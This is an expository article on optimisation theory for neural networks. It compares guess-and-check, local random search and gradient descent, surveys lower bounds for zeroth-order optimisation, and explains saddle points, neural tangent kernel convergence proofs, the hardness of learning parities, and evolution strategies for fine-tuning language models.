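Guess and check draws settings uniformly from the ball of radius 1 around the minimum. The target is a ball one-tenth as wide, so in 100 dimensions each guess has a 0.1^100 = 10^−100 chance of hitting it, and the expected number of guesses is 10^100. Partial progress is almost as hard to get. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that, for a broad class of bowl-like functions, the average lowest loss among λ random guesses is at least a constant times λ^(−2/N). At N = 100, making ten times as many guesses lowers this bound by only 4.5%. A regular grid is no better, since a bound in *Feedback Descent*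 (2025) implies that it would also need at least 10^100 points to be sure of hitting the target.

Local random search with the best step length removes the part of the displacement that lies along the chosen direction. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − cos² φ, which averages 0.99. At that rate, the required hundredfold reduction in squared distance takes about 460 steps. For large N, the number of steps is N × ln 100, or about 4.6N. A search that tries a move of preset length and keeps it if it helps cannot do better on average, because no preset length beats the best length for each direction. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018) uses this comparison to prove that such a search lowers the logarithm of the distance by at most 1/N per step on average.

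The gradient at x is x, so a gradient descent step with η = 1 lands on the minimum. With η = 0.1, as in the seedling example, it would take 22 steps, and in both cases the number of steps doesn't depend on N.

These steps take different amounts of computation, so the table converts everything into loss evaluations. The bowl is a parabola along any line, so two new evaluations per step are enough to find the lowest point on that line. A gradient computed by backpropagation counts as five evaluations.

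| Method | N = 2 | N = 100 | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | 100 | 10^100 | 10^1,000,000,000 |
| Local random search, best step length | 14 | about 920 | about 9.2 billion |
| Slopes measured one by one, then one step | 3 | 101 | 1,000,000,001 |
| Backpropagation, then one step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The third row is close to the best result possible using only loss values. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* that N + 1 exact values are enough to find the minimum of an N-dimensional round bowl of known curvature, and that no deterministic method can guarantee an accurate answer with fewer than N − 1. For the 100-dimensional bowl, such a method needs at least 99 evaluations for that guarantee, compared with the equivalent of five using backpropagation.

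### Stretching the bowl

A round bowl is an unusually easy case for gradient descent, because the direction of steepest descent points straight at the minimum. If the bowl instead has curvature 100 along 50 of its axes and curvature 1 along the other 50, its condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 100.

At each step, gradient descent multiplies the displacement along every axis by 1 − η × curvature. With η = 1, the factor for the steep axes would be −99 and the loss would grow rapidly. Any η above 0.02 makes the steep displacements grow. With η = 0.01, the steep displacements vanish in one step, but the flat ones shrink by only 1% per step, so cutting them tenfold takes 230 steps instead of one. In general, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ. Accelerated gradient methods, such as the one Nesterov published in 1983, also use earlier steps to choose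 the next move, and the number of steps they need grows only in proportion to √κ.

Local random search is also slow. Starting from a point displaced only along the flat axes, it takes about 11,000 steps to cut the distance tenfold, about 50 times as many as gradient descent. Stich and colleagues proved a looser general bound of about κ × N × ln 100, or 46,000 steps, for a hundredfold cut in the loss.

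The gap can also be much smaller than N. If only one of the 100 axes has curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 1, gradient descent still takes 230 steps, because that one axis limits η. Local random search takes only about 600, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the steep axis and so allow much longer moves. Gasnikov and colleagues make a similar point about coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time and can use a different step length for each. A search without gradients may therefore need N times as many steps, but on some losses it needs fewer. This may be part of why zeroth-order training works on language models at all.

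### What the theorems guarantee

The general results give the number of loss values a method needs to come within ε of the lowest possible loss. They mostly concern convex losses, so they don't establish the number needed for neural networks, whose losses are more complicated.

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed a method that replaces the gradient with an estimate from two loss values. It draws a random direction u, evaluates the loss at the current point and a small distance μ along u, and uses

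(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ × u

as if it were the gradient. On average this is exactly the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the loss, but a single estimate is very noisy, and the noise grows with N. The theorem, which Nesterov later published with Spokoiny, assumes a convex loss with curvature at most c, a minimum within distance D of the start, and exact loss values. Ordinary gradient descent then needs on the order of cD²/ε gradients, and the two-value method needs on the order of N × cD²/ε loss values to reach the same accuracy on average. With acceleration the figures are √(cD²/ε) gradients and N√(cD²/ε) values. If the loss has kinks, their analysis of the two-value method gives a factor of N² instead, which later work by Shamir reduced to N with a symmetric version of the estimate.

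When the loss comes from a random sample of the data, as in SGD, each value is noisy. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied this case for convex losses with bounded slopes in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*. A method that can evaluate two settings on the same sample needs on the order of N/ε² evaluations, and no method can do better in the worst case. Methods that use gradients need on the order of 1/ε². A method that gets only one value per sample needs on the order of N²/ε². Using the same sample twice helps because both values share much of the noise, which cancels when the method subtracts one from the other.

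In some problems the only feedback is which of two settings is better, and even that may be wrong. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied both such comparisons and noisy loss values, for losses that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With N parameters and T queries, no method can guarantee that the expected error falls faster than √(N/T), so halving it takes about four times as many queries. Their algorithm uses only comparisons and comes within a factor of N of this limit, ignoring logarithmic factors.

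These limits depend on noise. For exact values, it was long unclear whether the factor of N was necessary. A gradient contains N numbers and a loss value contains one, which suggests a factor of N, but an exact real number has infinitely many digits and could in principle carry any amount of information. Several papers settled much of this question in 2026.

Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, use the same assumptions as the theorem of Nesterov and Spokoiny. They prove that any method, random or not, needs at least on the order of

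N × min{N, √(cD²/ε)}

exact values. Accelerated gradient descent needs on the order of √(cD²/ε) gradients, so at moderate accuracy the extra factor of N is unavoidable. This already holds for quadratic bowls. The first N inside the brackets is there because a quadratic with N parameters has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 coefficients. For N = 100, a method can therefore work out the entire function from 5,151 values, whatever accuracy it needs.

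For convex losses with kinks, Kerger's *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that methods without randomness need about N² exact loss values, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an error proportional to 1/√N. With slopes, about N queries are enough. The best previous lower bound for exact values was also about N, and the gap had been open since 1996. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The proof shows that until a method has made enough queries, two functions that fit all the values so far have minima far apart, so whatever setting the method returns is wrong for at least one of them. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for methods that use randomness, so drawing at random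 doesn't avoid the extra factor. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) finds the same factor in a lower bound for losses that are not convex.

*Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) derives the upper limits from a simple method that measures all the slopes one by one and passes them to an accelerated gradient method. This method reaches the target in about 2√(cD²/ε) steps, using at most N + 1 loss values per step. At moderate accuracy, then, no other way of using loss values can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

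### Why keeping the current position matters more

Local random search and guess and check scale very differently with the number of parameters, N, though *Random search* describes both as scaling terribly. Doubling N from 100 to 200 doubles the number of steps in a local random search on the round bowl, from about 460 to about 920, but squares the number of guesses in guess and check, from 10^100 to 10^200.

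Because local random search keeps its current position, each step only has to improve on the last point by about 1%, which a random direction does on average. Guess and check has to make the whole improvement in a single draw. Local random search therefore takes roughly N times as long as gradient descent in these problems, while guess and check takes longer by a factor that grows exponentially with N.

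If the function is a round bowl with N parameters, someone who knows its shape can choose N + 1 points in advance, evaluate them all, and calculate where the minimum is, without moving from one point to a better one. Guess and check makes no such calculation, and no calculation would be enough for convex functions in general. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) cites an earlier proof that a method whose points all come from a distribution fixed in advance needs a number of points that grows exponentially with N to get even within a constant error of the minimum.

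Between these extremes are methods that evaluate many points at once, then use the results to choose the next batch. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, show that in most of the high-dimensional settings they study, a method that makes a polynomial number of queries per round still needs, in the worst case, nearly as many rounds as one that queries a single point at a time. This holds even when every query returns the slopes as well as the loss.

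## When following the gradient works and when it fails

A neural network's loss can have more than one minimum, and the gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters. Descent could therefore stop at a minimum where the gradient is zero but the loss is still much higher than it would be elsewhere. A general guarantee that descent will avoid this is unlikely, because fitting a network is computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice, however, descent from random starting weights usually brings large networks close to zero training loss.

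### Most flat points are saddles

A point where all the slopes are zero doesn't have to be a minimum. It can also be a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A small change to the seedling model produces one. Fix the height at planting at 1 centimetre and make the growth rate a product of two weights:

height = u × v × weeks + 1

This is a network with one hidden neuron and no activation function. Its loss on the three measurements is 5/3 × (uv − 2)². At u = v = 0, both slopes are zero and the loss is 6.67. Raising both weights together from there lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, so u = v = 0 is a saddle point. The table shows gradient descent from u = v = 0.001 with η = 0.1.

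| Steps taken | u and v | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 6.49 |
| 12 | 0.449 | 5.39 |
| 13 | 0.718 | 3.67 |
| 14 | 1.073 | 1.20 |
| 15 | 1.377 | 0.02 |

The loss hardly changes for ten steps and is almost zero five steps later. Near the saddle, each step multiplies the distance from it by 5/3, so starting a thousand times closer would add only about 14 steps. From a start this close, descent ends at the saddle only if u is exactly −v, which has probability zero when the starting weights are random.

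A flat point is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in all N directions. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, only one flat point in 2^N would be a minimum. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) draws on more careful calculations for random functions, which show that flat points with a higher loss have a larger share of downward directions. When such functions have many parameters, almost every flat point well above the lowest loss is a saddle, and nearly all minima have a loss close to the lowest.

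To test this on neural networks, they searched for flat points in the loss of a small network trained on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The flat points with higher losses did have a larger share of downward directions. Many other directions were almost level, creating plateaus that look like minima and can slow descent for a long time.

This evidence removes one reason to expect gradient descent to fail, but doesn't show that it succeeds. The networks were small, and the number of flat points doesn't determine which ones gradient descent will approach.

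In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along a straight line in parameter space from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. They found no significant obstacles in a variety of networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the measurement on larger networks and found that the loss fell steadily along the line only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the error stayed at chance level until near the end of the line, and for a standard network on ImageNet it stayed there until the very end. Gradient descent must therefore reach the trained weights by a curved route, which it finds one step at a time.

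### Why a wide network can fit any labels

A stronger explanation comes from following the model's predictions instead of its weights. It goes in five steps:

1. For each training example, take the gradient of the prediction (not of the loss). This lists how much the prediction changes when each parameter increases slightly.
2. For any two examples, multiply their gradients entry by entry and add up the results. This overlap measures how much a correction for one example also changes the prediction for the other.
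3. Put the overlaps for all pairs of examples into a square table. This table is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.
4. During descent with very small steps, the predictions change at a rate equal to the table multiplied by the list of errors. If the table's smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, every pattern of errors shrinks, at least as fast as e^(−λt) over time t.
5. In a very wide network the table hardly changes during training, so the errors keep shrinking until they are gone.

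In the original seedling model, raising w by 1 increases the prediction for a given week by that week's number, and raising b by 1 increases it by 1. The overlap of two weeks is therefore the product of their week numbers, plus 1.

| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Multiplying this table by errors of 1, −2 and 1 gives zero in every row (the last row gives 1 − 6 + 5). Descent cannot reduce these errors because they form a bend, which no straight line can fit. Adding a third parameter, multiplied by the square of the week number, changes the rows to (1, 1, 1), (1, 3, 7) and (1, 7, 21). No pattern of nonzero errors now gives zero in every row, so descent can fit any three measurements.

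The overlaps in this example stay fixed because the predictions are linear in the parameters. In a neural network the overlaps depend on the current weights, so λ could start positive but not stay positive. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the table stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Roughly, if a layer has m neurons and each one's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√m, then each neuron's weights need to move only about 1/√m as far, because many small changes add up to the required correction.

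*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) proved that a finite width is enough for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The overlaps in such a network depend on which neurons are on for each input. If the weights stay near their starting values, few neurons switch on or off, so λ stays positive and the training loss falls exponentially towards zero. The theorem assumes that no input is a multiple of another. It also needs a width on the order of n⁶/λ⁴, where n is the number of training examples, and n⁶ alone is 10^18 for 1,000 examples.

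Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to SGD and to networks with many layers, including common image-recognition designs. They showed that the loss is almost convex in a large region around the random starting point, so there are no poor local minima nearby. The network width they require grows as a power of the number of examples and layers, and they acknowledge that it may be too large for practical networks.

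Both proofs hold for arbitrary labels, including random ones, so they explain why descent can fit the training data but not why the fitted network would do well on new data.

### What these proofs leave out

In the networks these proofs describe, the hidden neurons compute almost the same thing after training as they did at the random start. In practice, networks usually learn features, meaning their hidden neurons come to respond to useful patterns in the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the first case lazy training and the second rich training. Their example is a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate one with three neurons. When they multiply the larger network's output by 30, the loss falls but the weights barely move. When they multiply it by 0.1, the weights grow and line up with those of the three neurons.

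Lazy theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. It may still apply to some kinds of training, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a language model stays close to the lazy case when it is adapted to a new task.

More recent theory covers networks whose features change during training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide networks that start with smaller output weights than usual, which forces the hidden layers to change more. They proved that the hidden values for one training example never become a weighted sum of those for the others. The output layer can therefore correct any remaining errors, so if training converges, it does so at the lowest possible loss, but the theorem doesn't establish that training converges.

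Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, removed the need for infinite width and covered many designs, including a common form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Only one layer has to be wide, with more neurons than the number of training examples times the number of values in each output. For 1,000 examples with ten output values each, that is just over 10,000 neurons instead of 10^18. The proof uses the inequality

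(length of the gradient)² ≥ 2μ × loss / number of examples

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK at the current weights. Wang shows that μ is positive at every step from almost every starting point, so the slope can't vanish while the loss is above zero. But μ can shrink during training, and then a tiny slope is compatible with a substantial loss. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, and it assumes a squared loss, smooth activation functions and gradients computed on all the data.

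Large language models cannot meet even this width condition, because they are trained on trillions of tokens and have far fewer neurons in any layer. Simon and colleagues write that there is still no unified theory of training in which both the features and the predictions change.

### More parameters can make descent easier

Adding parameters can help gradient descent because, at a given setting, an extra parameter can raise the kernel's smallest eigenvalue but never lower it, which leaves descent fewer ways to get stuck. In the earlier example with 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, one more neuron adds only about 1% to the computation for each gradient. In Du and colleagues' theorem, the rate at which the error falls doesn't depend on the width.

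Guess and check doesn't benefit from extra width the way gradient descent does. In Peleg and Hein's tests, a random guess was about as likely to fit the training data when the network was wider, and for larger training sets extra width may make a fit less likely.

### Starting weights, normalisation and step size

Descent works only if the starting weights suit the network. If all weights start at zero, the slopes can all be zero too, as at the saddle in the two-weight model. Two hidden neurons that start with identical weights always get identical slopes, so they stay identical. Random starting weights avoid both problems, but they must also be the right size.

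Allen-Zhu and colleagues draw the weights between hidden layers of m neurons from a normal distribution with variance 2/m. ReLU removes half of the signal's average squared size, and the factor of 2 makes up for it. With a variance of 1/m, the squared size would halve in each layer and be about 10^15 times smaller after 50 layers. With 4/m, it would grow by the same factor. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would shrink or grow similarly.

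Normalisation controls these sizes throughout training. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values (2, 4, 6) and (200, 400, 600) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the next layer receives inputs of the same size. Many networks also use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wang shows that adding even a small multiple of the input generally prevents a layer from losing information that later layers need.

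The step size η must be small enough for the highest curvature that descent meets. In the two-weight model, every setting with uv = 2 is a minimum, but their curvatures differ. Descent can settle at u = v = 1.41 only if η is below 0.15, and at u = 4, v = 0.5 only if η is below 0.037. Wang's theorem gives a similar limit, based on the highest curvature in the region that training can reach. With standard starting weights, that limit depends on the network's depth and its narrower dimensions but not on its largest width, so widening a layer needn't require smaller steps.

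### A task with almost no slope

A network can meet all these conditions and still fail, because for some tasks the gradient contains almost no information about the answer. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the label is "odd" or "even" depending on the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions. If the subset is positions 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three ones there, so its label is "odd". Changing a bit reverses the label if the bit is in the subset and has no effect otherwise.

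Knowing only part of the subset doesn't help predict the label. If the subset is positions 1 and 2, a guess of positions 1 and 3 predicts the label correctly only when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is half the time. The same holds for any two different subsets, so even a guess that gets all but one position right predicts the label no better than chance.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to learn random parities. Their networks had 10n hidden neurons, enough to compute any parity of n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than chance. The explanation is that the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is the right one. For a squared loss the argument runs as follows:

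1. Write the labels as +1 and −1. The slope for a weight is the average over inputs of (prediction − label) × g, where g is how fast the prediction changes with that weight.
2. This average has two parts. The average of prediction × g is the same for every secret subset. Only the average of label × g, the correlation between the label and g, depends on the subset.
3. Any two parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated and behave like perpendicular axes. There are 2^n of them, one for each subset.
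4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of g with all the parities add up to the average of g². The average squared correlation with one parity is therefore 2^n times smaller.

If G² is the average of g² summed over all the weights, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset has a typical length of at most

G / 2^(n/2)

For n = 30 this is G/32,768, and for n = 100 it is about G/10^15. An estimate from B random examples has noise on the order of G/√B, so B would have to be around 2^n for the signal to stand out from the noise. For n = 30 that is about a billion examples, which is the number of possible inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design, so a wider or deeper network would have the same problem.

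The task is easy for an algorithm that solves equations. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the subset, and slightly more than n examples are enough if the labels contain no errors. Gradient descent fails because it uses the examples only through averages. Theorists study this limitation with the statistical query model, in which an algorithm can obtain the average of any quantity over the data, but only approximately. No algorithm restricted to such queries can learn random parities efficiently.

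*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the argument to any family of almost pairwise independent targets, finding that the gradient is similarly uninformative unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument concerns a subset chosen at random, so it leaves open whether a network could learn one particular parity known in advance. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that gradient descent with added noise also fails on any fixed parity above a minimum size, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

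These failures don't contradict the convergence proofs. A sufficiently wide network can fit any parity labels it trains on, just as it can fit random ones. But it doesn't learn the parity rule, so it still does no better than chance on new inputs.

### A few bits hidden among many

Parity is easier for gradient descent to learn when the subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on parities of k bits hidden among n, with n up to 30 and k up to 4, using fresh random examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, each configuration solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, written n^O(k).

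This is close to the best that such methods can do. With a constant level of noise, a statistical-query algorithm needs on the order of n^k queries, or 125,000 for n = 50 and k = 3. But 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right subset, since each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones.

Someone who knows that the answer is a parity can also test every possible subset. The table assumes a million tests per second.

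| Hidden subset | Possible subsets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 of 30 bits | 27,405 | 0.03 seconds |
| Any number of 30 bits | 1.07 × 10^9 | 18 minutes |
| Any number of 50 bits | 1.13 × 10^15 | 36 years |

Enumeration beats gradient descent on small cases, and it solves the 30-bit problem on which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' networks made no progress. But it has a large advantage because it searches only among parities, while gradient descent has to search among all the functions the network can compute. Guessing the network's weights would be far slower than enumerating subsets. Barak and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random network even resembling a given small parity falls exponentially with n.

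During most of a run, the loss and accuracy stay at chance level, and then the network suddenly solves the task. This looks as if SGD were wandering at random until it stumbled on the answer. Several measurements count against that:

- In a random search, about 67,000 of every million runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues made a million runs of SGD, and none finished much earlier than the median.
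- Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they used different random examples.
- Extra neurons would speed up a random search in proportion to their number, because they would be searching in parallel. In SGD the improvement levelled off as the networks grew wider.

A small example shows how SGD can find the bits that a parity depends on. The input is five bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is the parity of the first two, which is their product. The model is a single ReLU neuron whose five weights all start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the slope of the loss is −0.1875 for each of the first two weights and +0.0625 for each of the other three. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the first two weights and lowers the rest, which identifies the bits in the subset even though one neuron can't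 compute this parity.

As n grows, the difference between the two kinds of slope shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For k = 3 and n = 50 this is about 2,500, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A subset drawn at random from subsets of all sizes typically contains about half of the bits, so the difference is far too small to detect.

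With small batches, each step is mostly noise, but the small push towards the right weights accumulates. Barak and colleagues tracked the farthest that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while the loss was still flat, and it followed a different course when they trained on random labels. Similarly, the weights in the two-weight seedling model grow at every step, long before the loss changes noticeably.

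The proofs cover less than the experiments. For ordinary ReLU networks, the theorem needs special starting weights and batches of about n^k examples, while the experiments sometimes succeeded with one example at a time. The paper also proves that no fixed kernel of modest size can represent all these parities well, so the small networks in the experiments must have learned features, which the lazy theory leaves out.

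### Making the slope informative again

Extra information in the training data can make a hard parity learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with groups of images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes in the group. Networks trained only on that label made slower progress with larger groups, and none once the groups were large enough. When the loss also scored the network's answer for each image, networks made more progress in 2,500 training steps than they did in 20,000 steps without the per-image scores.

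For bits, the extra information can be the parity computed one bit at a time. If the subset is positions 4, 9 and 17, the training data can include bit 4, then the parity of bits 4 and 9, then the parity of all three. Each new value depends on the previous one and a single new bit. For a subset of 25 bits among 50, a learner then makes 25 choices among at most 50 positions, instead of one choice among 1.3 × 10^14 subsets.

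*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a simple transformer can learn parities by gradient descent when it writes out intermediate results before its answer, which is called chain of thought. In the proof, the model combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, so 8 bits take three rounds. In each round, the gradient concentrates on the weights that connect a result to the two values it depends on. For the parity of all the input bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning guarantee with intermediate steps and a much weaker one without them.

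A network can also learn from intermediate steps and later do without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on the parity of 12 bits among 25, with a tenth of the labels wrong. There are 5.2 million ways to choose the 12 bits, and direct training failed. They then added 11 hints to each input, giving the parities of the first of the 12 bits, the first two, and so on up to the first eleven. With all the hints present, the label depends only on the last hint and the twelfth bit. Once the network has learned to use that bit, removing the last hint requires it to find only the eleventh. They removed the hints one at a time until the network computed the parity from the 25 bits alone. Training on a mixture of all the stages also worked.

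Direct training failed because the gradient didn't lead to weights that compute this parity, even though such weights exist. With the hints, the gradient did lead to them, but whoever wrote the hints had to know the secret subset. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that the method works in polynomial time for a simplified transformer. That model has a built-in function that separates odd from even, so training only has to find which bits to count.

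The method has a drawback. In related experiments, transformers learned to keep a running total for up to 25 steps without writing it down. They often did well on inputs like those in training, but on other inputs they were less reliable than models that wrote out every step.

Reinforcement learning can have the same difficulty when a model is rewarded only for a complete correct solution. On a chain of parity problems, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) explains that an unguided model has an exponentially small chance of finding an answer that earns any reward. Until it finds one, its search is much like guess and check. Revealing part of the solution turns each three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which the model can learn from far fewer examples.

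Changing which inputs appear in training can help even without hints. Suppose each bit is +1 in 90% of the examples instead of half, and the subset contains 12 bits. The average of the label times a bit is then 0.8^11, or 0.086, for bits in the subset and 0.8^13, or 0.055, for the others. With 20,000 examples, the difference is more than four times the sampling error, so we can identify most of the subset from these averages. With balanced bits, both averages would be zero. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that neural networks can learn parities from one kind of unbalanced data. A network that has learned the rule from such data can also apply it to balanced inputs.

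Recent attacks on learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, convert ordinary examples into ones with more informative gradients, as *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* describes. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) proves more generally that if gradient descent can learn a family of functions under every possible input distribution, then weighted sums of random features can approximate most of those functions too. Any advantage gradient training has over random features on images or text must therefore depend partly on how that data is distributed.

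## Training by small random changes

Since 2023, researchers have used local random search to fine-tune language models, which means training a pretrained model further for a particular task. The results sometimes match or beat those of methods that use backpropagation, even though the factor-of-N bounds suggest that local random search should be far too slow for a model with billions of parameters.

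### An evolution strategy, step by step

The best-known method of this kind is the evolution strategy (ES). Qiu, Gan and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), used a simple version to fine-tune language models. At each step, ES makes P copies of the model, where P is the population size, and changes each weight in each copy by a random amount, typically about σ. It then scores each copy, for example by the share of puzzles it solves.

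1. For each copy, draw N random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This list, ε, is the copy's perturbation.
2. Add σε to the current weights θ to make the copy.
3. Run every copy on the task and record its score.
4. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Call the result Z.
5. Replace θ by θ + α × (the average of Zε over all copies), where α is the step size.
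6. Go back to line 1.

Each step computes the new weights from all the perturbations together, then discards the perturbed copies. A copy with a below-average score pushes the weights away from its own position.

For the seedling model, the score can be the negative of the loss. Four perturbations of length 0.5 from w = 0, b = 0 give an average loss of 12.00.

| Change to w | Change to b | Loss | Score relative to average |
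|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 11.54 | +0.46 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 11.94 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.00 | +5.00 |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | 17.53 | −5.53 |

Multiplying each change by its relative score and adding up the results gives 4.33 for w and 3.00 for b. The gradient of the loss at this point is −8.67 for w and −6.00 for b, so the sum points in the direction of steepest descent. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation would affect only the length of the step.

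The match is exact here because the perturbations form two opposite pairs at right angles and the loss is quadratic. With random perturbations, the estimate matches the gradient only on average. If g is the gradient of the score, a small perturbation σε changes the score by about σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …). Multiplying this change by ε₁ and averaging gives σg₁, because ε₁² averages 1 and the product of two independent entries averages 0. The same holds for every other entry, so the average of the score change times ε is σ times the gradient.

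With larger perturbations, the average gives the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the mean score of all the copies that the perturbations could produce:

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε), with gradient (1/σ) × average of R(θ + σε)ε

The smoothed score has a slope even where the score R itself jumps, as the number of solved puzzles does. ES can therefore train on scores that backpropagation can't differentiate. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that the smoothed gradient approaches the ordinary one as N grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√N. The condition arises because a perturbation is about σ√N long, so with a fixed σ the copies would move farther from the original model as N grows.

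Smoothing also favours settings whose neighbours score well. In a 2018 experiment by Lehman and colleagues, cited by Qiu and colleagues, training with ES made a network with nearly 167,000 weights more robust to changes in those weights than training with slopes measured at a single setting.

### Mutation and selection as a noisy gradient step

Natural selection also makes small random changes and keeps some of them. Under certain conditions, its average step points along the gradient of fitness:

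1. A parent has parameters θ and a mutant has θ + m. The mutation m is very small and equally likely to point in any direction.
2. The mutant replaces the parent with a probability that rises with its advantage in fitness. For a tiny mutation, this advantage depends only on how far m goes along the gradient.
3. Every mutation has an equally likely mirror image with the same part along the gradient and the opposite part sideways. Both succeed equally often, so the sideways parts cancel on average.
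4. Every uphill mutation has an equally likely downhill counterpart, which succeeds less often. The average change is therefore uphill.

The argument assumes that fitness is a fixed function of the parameters and that mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction. It also assumes that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. This last assumption is unnecessary if recombination lets each mutation spread independently of the others.

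This result only establishes the average direction of the step, so it doesn't show that natural selection and SGD are equivalent, as people sometimes say. The step size depends on how selection works. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the advantage, the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. If the fitter of the two always wins, the average step is just as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

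SGD and random mutation also differ in their noise. In the seedling model at w = 0, b = 0, measurements with a steep slope for w also tend to have a steep slope for b (the correlation is 0.97), so the noise in SGD lies mostly along one line. Random mutations scatter equally in all directions, including those in which no measurement would push the parameters.

Another objection is that the result is almost unavoidable, because when moves are tiny and the method treats all directions alike, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another. Many local search methods would count as gradient descent by this standard, even though they differ greatly in speed and in how they respond to curvature.

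In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic prove that if a method keeps the best of many mutants, its step approaches a gradient step as the population grows to infinity and the step size shrinks to zero. They also calculate that in more than 100 dimensions, no realistic population would include a mutant within 30 degrees of the gradient, so this limit is far from practice.

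They nevertheless trained a network with 9,854 parameters on MNIST using only 20 mutants per step. Its accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps, or 16,000 scored mutants, compared with 10% for chance. They attribute this to many directions being good enough. Gradients they computed from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart, yet SGD makes progress with such gradients.

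AI training and biological evolution both make local improvements without foresight. Unlike guess and check, they build on what they already have. But evolution can find which directions help only by testing mutations, while gradient descent can calculate them. Biological fitness also changes as the environment and other organisms change.

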